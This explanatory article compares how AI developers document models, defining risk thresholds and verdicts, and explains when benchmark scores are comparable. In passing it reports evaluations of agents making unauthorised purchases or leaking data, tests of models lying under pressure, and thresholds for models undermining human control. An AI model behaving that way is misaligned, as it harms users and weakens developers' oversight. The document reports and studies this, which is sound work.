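# Comparing AI model documentation across companies and across releases

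## What do AI companies publish with a new model, and what does comparing it require?

The documentation an AI company publishes with a new model describes what the model is for, how it scored on tests of ability, which dangers the company looked for and what safeguards it put in place. Large developers now publish some form of documentation with most major models. They decide most of the contents themselves, although some laws now require particular disclosures, and they change the format from one release to the next. Readers still use the documents to compare models, partly because outsiders could not run many of the tests, such as the safety tests OpenAI builds from its users' conversations.

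### The types of document

The model card came first. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a structured sheet to accompany a trained machine-learning model. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) says they wanted it to cover the model's version and type, intended and out-of-scope uses, test data and metrics, results, ethical considerations and known limits. Practice fell well short of this proposal. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that the evaluation and limitations sections were among those developers filled in least often.

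A system card covers more than a model card. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) uses the term for a disclosure about an entire AI system, which may combine several models with other components. OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 fits this definition, because GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, some smaller fallbacks and a router that chose between them. Anthropic uses the term for a document about one model release, covering the model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to deploy it. But Anthropic's usage is inconsistent. In the change log of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), one entry corrects "model card" to "system card" on page 13, and an entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

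OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also each have a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Some companies put the results of those tests in the system card, while others publish them separately. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for example, covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, automated machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports on a separate schedule, most recently in August 2026.

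The launch page is the announcement on the company's website, and it is the most promotional of the documents published with a new model. It usually has a table or chart of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most people will see a model's scores there, often next to those of competitors.

### Four releases from autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a launch page, a short safety overview and a long system card. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the headline scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive reasoning) and 100% on ExploitBench (computer security). The *Safety overview* lists the main safety findings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with the same findings, then covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, health advice, factual errors and alignment. It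 also reports that, under OpenAI's safety framework, Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept editing the card after publication. The change log has six entries for September, including one for health scores corrected after a misconfigured test and others for new appendices on two sibling models and a separate agent product. The documentation for GPT-6 Sol is at the back of the Astra card.

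Anthropic puts much more into one document. Its November release has two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but they are one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A single system card covers both. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, outlines its structure. Section 2 contains the safety-framework tests and a report by the outside evaluator METR, and later sections cover cybersecurity, safeguards and the model's safety when it acts as an agent. The card for the preceding version ran to more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

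Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October with two posts. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the safety work. The details are in a third document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which Google organised by type of danger. It covers misuse (weapons, hacking, manipulation) first, then loss of control, and the alignment assessment starts only on page 90. Google also uses its own terms for its other documents. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (Google, 2025), a model card is a summary of essential information that the company may update, and a technical report is closer to an academic paper.

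Meta's launch post from September, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), takes three minutes to read and centres on a scorecard. The scorecard compares the model with its predecessor and two competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both at their "max" setting. Meta held back Muse Spark's own max setting until it had finished additional safety testing, so readers have to check which setting produced Meta's column and whether customers could use it yet. Meta had described its general approach to testing five months earlier, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

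OpenAI describes how good its model is at hacking in the opening overview of its card, Anthropic in section 3 of its card, and Google in section 3.2.2 of a report that isn't called a card. These differences are inconvenient, but a patient reader or one with a decent search tool can still find the information.

The volume of this material is a bigger obstacle than how it is filed. For a project that condensed it into trading cards, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, or about 33 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Their site, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has since grown to 28 models from nine developers, and lists the Astra card at 28,000 words. Campsie and colleagues found that two releases could each come with extensive tables and still share "relatively little clean, head-to-head evidence".

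### Five conditions for a comparison

What would clean evidence look like? Two published results support a comparison when:

1. each result belongs to the exact model that the reader takes it to describe;
2. both results measure the same property;
3. both come from the same test, in the same version;
4. the testers ran that test under the same conditions;
5. where the reader compares conclusions as well as scores, both companies used the same rule to get from one to the other.

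Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, will serve to show how each of these can fail.

One model name can cover several versions, because developers keep training until shortly before release, update models afterwards and sell one model in several configurations. A precise comparison therefore has to identify the snapshot, meaning one exact, dated version. Suppose Alder tests its March snapshot and publishes a score of 71%. In April it releases a later snapshot with more safety training, and a customer who repeats the test gets 64%. Both figures are correct, so a Birch model that scores 68% is behind Alder's March snapshot but ahead of the April one. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy saved just before the end of development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats safety results for GPT-5.5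 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it expects the difference to matter, which is a reasonable way to limit testing. Developers also test helpful-only models, which have reduced safety training, to learn what a model can do when it does not refuse. These scores are informative about ability, but they describe a model that ordinary customers never get.

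Whether two companies measured the same property is harder to check, because different properties can have the same name. Alder and Birch both report "97% safe on harmful requests", but Alder counts the requests its model refused outright, while Birch counts the replies that contained nothing its policy forbids. A long, harmless answer to an alarming question therefore passes Birch's test. A model trained by Birch to give careful partial answers would score poorly by Alder's measure. OpenAI's main measure in the Astra card is like Birch's, and it depends on what OpenAI's own policy forbids.

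A test can have several versions. Suppose Alder's model gets 400 of 500 questions right, or 80%. The maintainers then remove 50 questions with faulty answer keys, and Birch reports 84% on the remaining 450. Alder's score on those 450 could be anything from 78% (if its model got all the deleted questions right) to 89% (if it got them all wrong), so the published figures don't show which model did better. Tests with similar names can also differ greatly in content. OpenAI reports Astra's scores on four variants of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, as 95.5, 64.7, 58.3 and 36.6. In the Opus 4.6 change log, Anthropic corrects "OSWorld", the name of a test of computer use, to "OSWorld-Verified".

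Even on identical questions, a score depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the general word for the effort to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Part of it is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Another part is reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model may use on intermediate steps before it answers. Imagine that Alder's and Birch's models are equally good, with a 40% chance of solving any given task. Alder allows one attempt and reports 40%. Birch allows five and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which gives 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. (The gain would be smaller in practice, since some tasks defeat a model every time.)

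More effort does not always mean a higher score, so readers can't rely on effort levels to guess the direction of the error in a comparison. In the change log of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test, Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high".

Safeguards are a test condition too, and OpenAI varies them within the Astra card. It ran the main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, but the tests for under-18 users with the relevant protections in place. In another test, OpenAI gave its models office tasks with opportunities to do damage, such as making unauthorised purchases or leaking data. Without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. With the policy, which is the default for users, the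 rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra, the newer model, did better in both settings, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy and less than three times with it. If one company published only results without such a policy and a competitor published only results with one, readers could not meaningfully compare them.

The last condition concerns verdicts. A safety framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own rule for deciding whether a model has reached one. Alder's and Birch's models both score 45% on the same test of laboratory troubleshooting, under the same conditions. Under Alder's rule, a model reaches the threshold if it scores above the human expert average of 40%. Birch treats the score as one input for a panel of biologists, who conclude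 that the model would add little to what a determined person could already do. Alder therefore reports "threshold reached" in its model card and Birch reports "threshold not reached", although their test results are identical.

Two scores can still be compared when a condition is not met, if the reader knows what differed and which model the difference favors. If Alder's model scores higher with one attempt than Birch's does with five, Alder's is still ahead, and only the size of the gap is unknown. Readers cannot correct for a difference that was not disclosed. This is why the AI Research Center argues that a score means little without details such as the test version, prompt format, scoring method, model version and tool access, and why the NTIA objected that readers of existing cards cannot tell whether a developer doesn't know something or left it out. Even when all five conditions are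 met, scores vary by chance, and repeating the same test on the same model snapshot will often give a slightly different number.

### Between companies, and over time

The importance of each of the five conditions depends on the decision a comparison is meant to inform. A hospital choosing a supplier wants to compare companies at a single date. It needs results for the configuration it would buy, tested in a setting like its own, and a brand-new test is fine as long as every candidate has been tested on it. A government deciding which developer to inspect also compares companies, but it looks mainly at verdicts, so the rule behind each verdict matters more to it than a few points on a benchmark.

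Forecasters compare models over time to learn how fast a dangerous capability is growing. Legislators want to know whether there is time to act before it reaches some level, and a company's own staff need to know whether a new model is safer than the one it replaces. All of them need tests that stay useful across releases, but a benchmark becomes saturated when leading models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so its successor cannot show an improvement there. OpenAI has already dropped two older tests of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) because recent models had saturated them. Dropping a test does no harm to a buyer choosing between current models, but it ends the record of how scores on that test change over time.

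OpenAI partly addresses this by including older models in the new card's tables, which allows a clean comparison across two or three generations. But it uses the latest versions of those models, whose scores may differ from the ones published at launch, and it warns that scores from earlier cards outside the new tables are generally not "directly comparable". Several years of cards therefore provide a series of short, overlapping comparisons that may not combine into one longer comparison.

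Some cards also rely on earlier cards for part of their content. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, describes the safety measures as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so readers need all three documents for the full account. According to Mowshowitz's outline, the Fable 5.2 card presents its update on alignment risk as a "delta", a change from an earlier assessment. This saves time for readers who have followed every release, but those who start with the newest card have to find the size of the risk in another document.

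## Do the companies mean the same thing by their terms and risk thresholds?

A verdict such as "High" or "CB-1" in a system card refers to a threshold that the company wrote itself. The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI cover much the same dangers, but they differ on who the model would be helping, how much help counts and what harm has to follow. One model could therefore cross a threshold at one company and none at another.

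The companies set out their risk thresholds in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is at version 3.4, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* at version 2, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) at version 3.1, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* at version 2. The latest text of xAI's framework (2026) took effect in June.

### Biological and chemical weapons

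The table below gives each company's levels for these weapons. Anthropic's wording is the short form from its Mythos 5.1 card. OpenAI's wording comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares frameworks and quotes them at length. "Uplift" means the help a model adds beyond what people could manage without it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular release is safe enough.

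| Company and level | Who gets help, and how much | Compared with what | Towards what harm | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Someone with a basic technical background"; "meaningfully help" | No baseline in the short definition | Synthesis of a known weapon | Anthropic's planned mitigations, beside separate recommendations for the industry |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Weapons developers, by "functionally replacing rare expert talent" | No baseline in the short definition | Novel weapons | The same arrangement |
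| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors; "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Creation of "known" threats | Safeguards before release, security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no one at all if the model works alone | No baseline in the definition | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or full synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |
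| Google DeepMind, tracked level | "Low to medium resourced actors"; "uplift" | A world without generative AI | Attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | Mitigations and a review of the remaining risk before release |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | "Low to medium resourced actors"; "uplift" | A world without generative AI | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same review plus a safety case; stronger security |
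| Meta, High | Anyone from low-skilled cells to well-funded experts; "substantially contribute" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Known or novel weapons | Release only if mitigations bring the risk down to "moderate" |
| Meta, Critical | The same people, through continued development or a release that would "uniquely enable" them | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Known or novel weapons | Further development only if risks are "within acceptable levels" |
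| xAI | No level defined | – | – | Heightened safeguards when a user's prompt shows intent to build such weapons |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High are the closest pair. Both concern a person with basic technical training and a weapon that already exists, but neither company puts a number on "meaningful". According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

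Google's levels don't correspond to the other two companies' levels, because Google defines the attacker by resources and the others by training. A virologist with a doctorate and a small budget is a low-resourced actor to Google but not a novice to OpenAI. Google also considers how much harm would result, while the other two consider how much the model helps the attacker. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making some toxin from 1% to 3%. OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether a tripling is meaningful. Google's staff would also need to estimate how many people would try and how many victims there would be each time someone succeeded. If the toxin could kill only three people, the model might stay below Google's severe level however much it helped.

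Companies also differ in how they separate their lower level from their upper one. Anthropic and OpenAI do it mainly by the novelty of the weapon and the expertise involved. Google does it by the size of the harm. Meta's High level covers every kind of attacker and weapon in its scenarios, and its Critical level depends mostly on whether the danger already arises while the model is in development.

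A model might be useless to amateurs but help a well-funded laboratory design a new pathogen. OpenAI would call it Critical, and Meta would call it at least High. Anthropic would report CB-2 only if the model could substitute for rare experts, not just speed up their work. Google might report that the model had reached neither of its weapons levels, since both concern actors with low to medium resources.

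A model can also be Critical at OpenAI without meeting Anthropic's short definition of CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. An example would be a model that ran laboratory equipment and synthesised a regulated, well-known pathogen without human help.

Even if two companies reached the same verdict about a model, they might still require different safeguards. When Google reviews the remaining risk, it may consider what rival models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models are already available with few protections, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. Two Google models at the same critical level could therefore need different safeguards, depending on what competitors had released. Meta instead gives an illustrative target for BioTIER, a test of requests that could support biological weapons. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of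 the time, and at least 40% under adversarial attack.

xAI refers to "risk tiers" and to thresholds in its June text but doesn't define any. It did have a number six months earlier. In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal test. That was a limit on how often the safeguards could fail. A very capable model with good filters would pass it, and an ignorant model that tried to answer everything would fail.

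### Cyberattacks and AI research

For cyberattacks the thresholds are further apart. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the company's Critical level. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Google has a single cyber level, for models that provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. A model that made human hackers far more productive could reach Google's level and still fall far short of OpenAI's Critical. It might even miss OpenAI's High, because *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that High requires "automating" such work.

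Meta's rule is the most specific. Its staff first give the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, it stays at "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta rates it High provisionally, blocks the release and moves on to harder tests. A complete break-in on a realistic corporate network, without setting off the standard alarms, is one result that would confirm the rating. Meta also counts large-scale scams as a cyber risk, but OpenAI's Critical definition does not include them.

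In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic says the model is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at hacking skills such as exploit development, and modestly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview. These comparisons help readers follow Anthropic's own models but don't place them on Google's or OpenAI's scale. In June, xAI wrote that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and running attack campaigns. Other companies use similar language when a model reaches a threshold, but xAI doesn't tie it to any level.

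Thresholds for AI research and development are also hard to compare because they depend on the company as well as the model. One of Google's two critical levels is for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other is for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. In one of Meta's scenarios, new capabilities emerge faster than the organisation can evaluate them, so Meta could in principle move further from the threshold by hiring more testers. OpenAI has a category called AI self-improvement, with its own High and Critical levels.

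Anthropic uses a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold. In version 3.0 of the RSP, it described this as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of RSP changes that it meant how fast AI capabilities improve overall, not how productive researchers are.

Researchers' productivity can rise much more than total progress does. Suppose half of normal yearly progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from additional computing power. If AI doubles what the researchers produce and the computing half stays the same, total progress is 0.5 + 1.0, or 1.5 times the normal rate. The researchers would have to become three times as productive to double it. A company that reports "our engineers are twice as productive" is therefore making a different claim from one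 that reports "progress has doubled", and only the second claim would meet Anthropic's test.

### Crossed, treated as crossed, not ruled out

The wording of a verdict also shows how sure the company was. A company that says a model has crossed a threshold believes the model has the capability. A company that says it is treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold is applying the safeguards without deciding whether it has. A company that says it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold has failed to show that the model is below it, which may be because the model is dangerous or because the tests are weak.

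Anthropic's recent cards on CB-1 show how easily a precaution can be mistaken for a finding. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, and it used the same verb for Opus 5. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the wording became "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". A spreadsheet with a column for CB-1 would have "yes" in all three rows. The difference would not be visible in the safeguards either, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anyone using the spreadsheet to work out when the capability arrived would get the date when Anthropic became cautious, which was before it became convinced.

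OpenAI moved between two of these verdicts in about a month. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It responded by pausing internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, isolating its test environments, and extending monitoring to every application in which Astra acts as an agent. In the September system card, OpenAI then placed Astra at Critical. August is the right date for OpenAI's precautions and September is a better one for the capability, although the model may have had the capability all along.

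Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness applies when, without further mitigations, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". OpenAI used "cannot rule out" for an open question, but under Google's definition it means that the model has reached the level. Google also has alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A headline that a Gemini model "hit a threshold" could refer to a tracked level, a critical level or an alert threshold.

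Negative verdicts vary just as much. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It again reported a result below CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". A plain "no" in a table would group these models with others that were far below the threshold.

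The most confusing case came in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents written a day apart. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for accelerating AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing the next day, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. But a database would record the threshold as "met" if it had one row per company and "not met" if it had one row per model.

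This would also complicate a comparison with Google, whose acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to speed up progress. Google could have the same expectations as Anthropic and still correctly report that it had not reached that level.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive gave a broader reason than the filing, saying that safety and security measures need to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

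### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's revisions are easy to follow because the company logs them publicly. In March 2025, with version 2.1, it added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This threshold, which became known as CBRN-4, sits above the existing CBRN-3, which covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling.

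In those versions, passing a threshold had a fixed consequence. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model under the ASL-2 standard if it was far enough from the thresholds. If the model had passed one, the company first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. The same version no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, so "ASL-3" meant a slightly weaker commitment than before.

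Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the new version, Anthropic moved the capability thresholds into a table of recommendations for the whole industry, with its own plans in a separate column. It also began publishing risk reports that cover all its deployed models. Version 3.1, in April, added the clarification about doubling and a statement that Anthropic could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

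In May, version 3.3 changed the CB-2 threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company terms, compares the two wordings. The old threshold was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires that the model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic described this as a clarification, but Anthropic's own log says that it "revises" the threshold to better match the threat the company has in mind. The practical effect is larger than "clarification" suggests, because a model could give an expert team a great deal of help and still fall below the new threshold if it couldn't replace the specialists the team lacks.

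Several older verdicts no longer translate as a result:

- **"ASL-3".** Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.5* reported that this model "remains at ASL-3". That describes a package of safeguards, and readers can't convert it directly into a CB level. The nearest match for CB-1 is the old CBRN-3, but CBRN-3 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and it included deploying a weapon as well as making one.
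- **"Does not cross AI R&D-4".** Anthropic gave this verdict on Opus 4.6 two weeks before version 3.0, while warning that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was getting harder. A model could automate entry-level research without doubling the pace of progress, so later verdicts of "not crossed" are about a different line.
- **"Not CB-2" or "not CBRN-4".** Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers is close to the old wording. Under that wording, a "no" would have been harder to defend.

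Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both the AI research threshold and the novel weapons threshold as updated since the previous risk report, but it doesn't show whether older models meet the new definitions.

The other companies have also changed or added risk thresholds. Google added its tracked levels in April 2026, so "no critical level reached" in an older report doesn't rule out that the model would have reached a tracked level. Meta used to define its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario, and now mostly asks whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework but published a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but anyone quoting an OpenAI risk level now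 has to check which document it comes from.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, covers twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven describe security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and nine say when they will run tests. Eight set conditions for halting development. Seven commit to full elicitation in their tests.

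METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common threats in the policies. Some companies also cover autonomous replication, persuasion or models that deceive their developers. This agreement about what to worry about makes a shared vocabulary look achievable.

But METR counted whether each element was present, not whether companies defined it in the same way, and it stresses that the policies differ substantially. For example, the passages it quotes show that Microsoft's High level and OpenAI's High level overlap only in part. Microsoft's High level for CBRN weapons covers meaningful help to a PhD-level expert with a novel threat or to someone with a STEM education with a known one. OpenAI has separate levels for helping novices with known threats and helping experts with highly dangerous novel ones.

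The counts are also becoming outdated. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google's and Meta's original framework, and the companies have since replaced all three. METR counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds based on a framework in which xAI promised quantitative ones, but xAI's June text contains none.

### Should the thresholds stay qualitative and company-specific?

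Microsoft has defended qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says the company wants a policy that can incorporate better testing methods as they mature. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro supports this argument. It called its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data were lacking, so a precise number based on them would look more reliable than it was.

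Numbers can also measure the wrong thing. Besides its 1-in-20 limit, xAI's December framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. That rule was easy to check, but it's hard to see why 49% should be acceptable and 51% not.

A separate argument for letting each company write its own threshold for AI research is that the threshold can refer to the company's own teams, so the company can use its own records as evidence. Google, for example, expects that no outside group will put significantly more effort into AI research with its models than Google does, so its records of how much the models have sped up its work are good evidence.

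Most of this is an argument against premature numbers, though, and companies can share a definition without sharing a number. Microsoft's levels, for example, are qualitative but still specify the attacker's education. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging consensus among the industry group's members on one core biosafety threshold. A month later, the group's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) described a similar consensus on which kinds of risk the frameworks should cover. Companies can also combine numbers with expert judgement, as Meta does in its cyber rule by applying a numerical gate first.

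Google also says that its recommended security levels will only be effective if the entire field applies them. This is a reason to want common definitions, because the field can hardly do that if each company decides differently when a model has reached the relevant threshold. Flexibility also has a drawback when the company that interprets the threshold wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that mostly welcomes the April update, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

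Companies have the strongest reason to share a definition for biological and chemical weapons, because the attacker and the weapon are the same whichever company built the model. The reason is weaker for AI research, because the same model could speed up one laboratory far more than another. Even there, companies could all estimate the pace of progress relative to the same historical period, as Anthropic tries to do.

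## When can two benchmark scores be compared?

Companies base many of their safety verdicts partly on benchmark scores, and most claims that one model is ahead of another are based on little else. A score is less objective than it looks beside a verdict such as "High", because it depends on choices that readers can't infer from the benchmark's name. Those choices can affect a score more than the difference between two models does.

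*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its November model, gives the model a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. About two weeks before that model came out, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of other companies' models, had put Claude Opus 5.5 first on HLE-Diamond with 68%. These two scores don't show that Fable 5.2 is about six points better, although that happens to be nearly right.

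HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from the original exam, and Artificial Analysis gave the models no tools. Anthropic's figure is for the older exam, and its models could use tools. The two sets of results look like this:

| Model | HLE with tools, from Anthropic's table | HLE-Diamond without tools, from Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Not yet released |
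| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 64% |

The fair comparison between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is in the first column, where the gap is 6.5 points. The two tests aren't interchangeable, even though Opus 5.5 has almost the same score on both. In the bottom two rows, Fable 5.1 is 8.4 points ahead of Astra in Anthropic's table and 4 points behind it in the other.

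### Which questions the model answered

HLE has had several sizes. An early description on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 3,000 questions, while the May 2025 revision has 2,500. Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions without images, so that it could compare models that can't process images. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because people often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part.

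HLE-Diamond includes images again, in 272 of its 1,000 questions. Models that can't accept images get only the text of those questions, and Artificial Analysis still scores these models on all 1,000 questions. If such a model answered 60% of the text-only questions correctly and none of the 272 with images, it would score 60% on a text-only exam and about 44% on HLE-Diamond.

The mix of topics in a benchmark also affects how two models compare. HLE-Diamond is half reasoning and half knowledge. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus 5.5 scored 58% on the knowledge half and Astra scored 50%, so Opus 5.5's whole lead comes from knowledge. With a different split, the gap could have been anything from zero to eight points.

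Testers sometimes remove easy questions from a benchmark, which can lower a model's score. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them in its main index, after dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Astra scored 72% on the 40. If it also solved the other 30 every time, it would score 84% on the full set ((0.72 × 40 + 30) ÷ 70).

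Questions are sometimes missing for technical reasons. OpenAI reportedly ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A model that solved 350 of those tasks (a round number for illustration, not GPT-5's result) would score 73.4% if the tester divided by 477 and 70% if the tester divided by 500. Dividing by 500 treats the 23 missing tasks as failures, which may be too harsh. If the model would have solved all 23, its full score would be 373 out of 500, or 74.6%. A rival that scored 72% on all 500 tasks could therefore be ahead or behind. The rival's developer could make the scores comparable by recalculating its own on the same 477 tasks, but only if OpenAI published the list.

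One row of Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 gives scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, for three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The Anthropic scores cannot be compared with the OpenAI score because, according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from a different set of tasks.

This problem is larger for composite indices. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 led its Intelligence Index with a score of 63. In October, Opus 5.5 led with 58. The top score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced and reweighted much of the index, not because models had become worse. The two scores are therefore on different scales. Alongside this change, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for tracking models over time.

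### What the model had to work with

When testing a model, testers may include worked examples in the prompt, ask for step-by-step reasoning or just pose the question. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how people report test results and concluded that a score can vary significantly with the prompt. They also tried to fill in a standard form for three models from published information. For OLMo-2, a small open model, the number of worked examples ranged from none to 15 depending on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis never uses worked examples, so this alone may make its scores for a model differ from the developer's.

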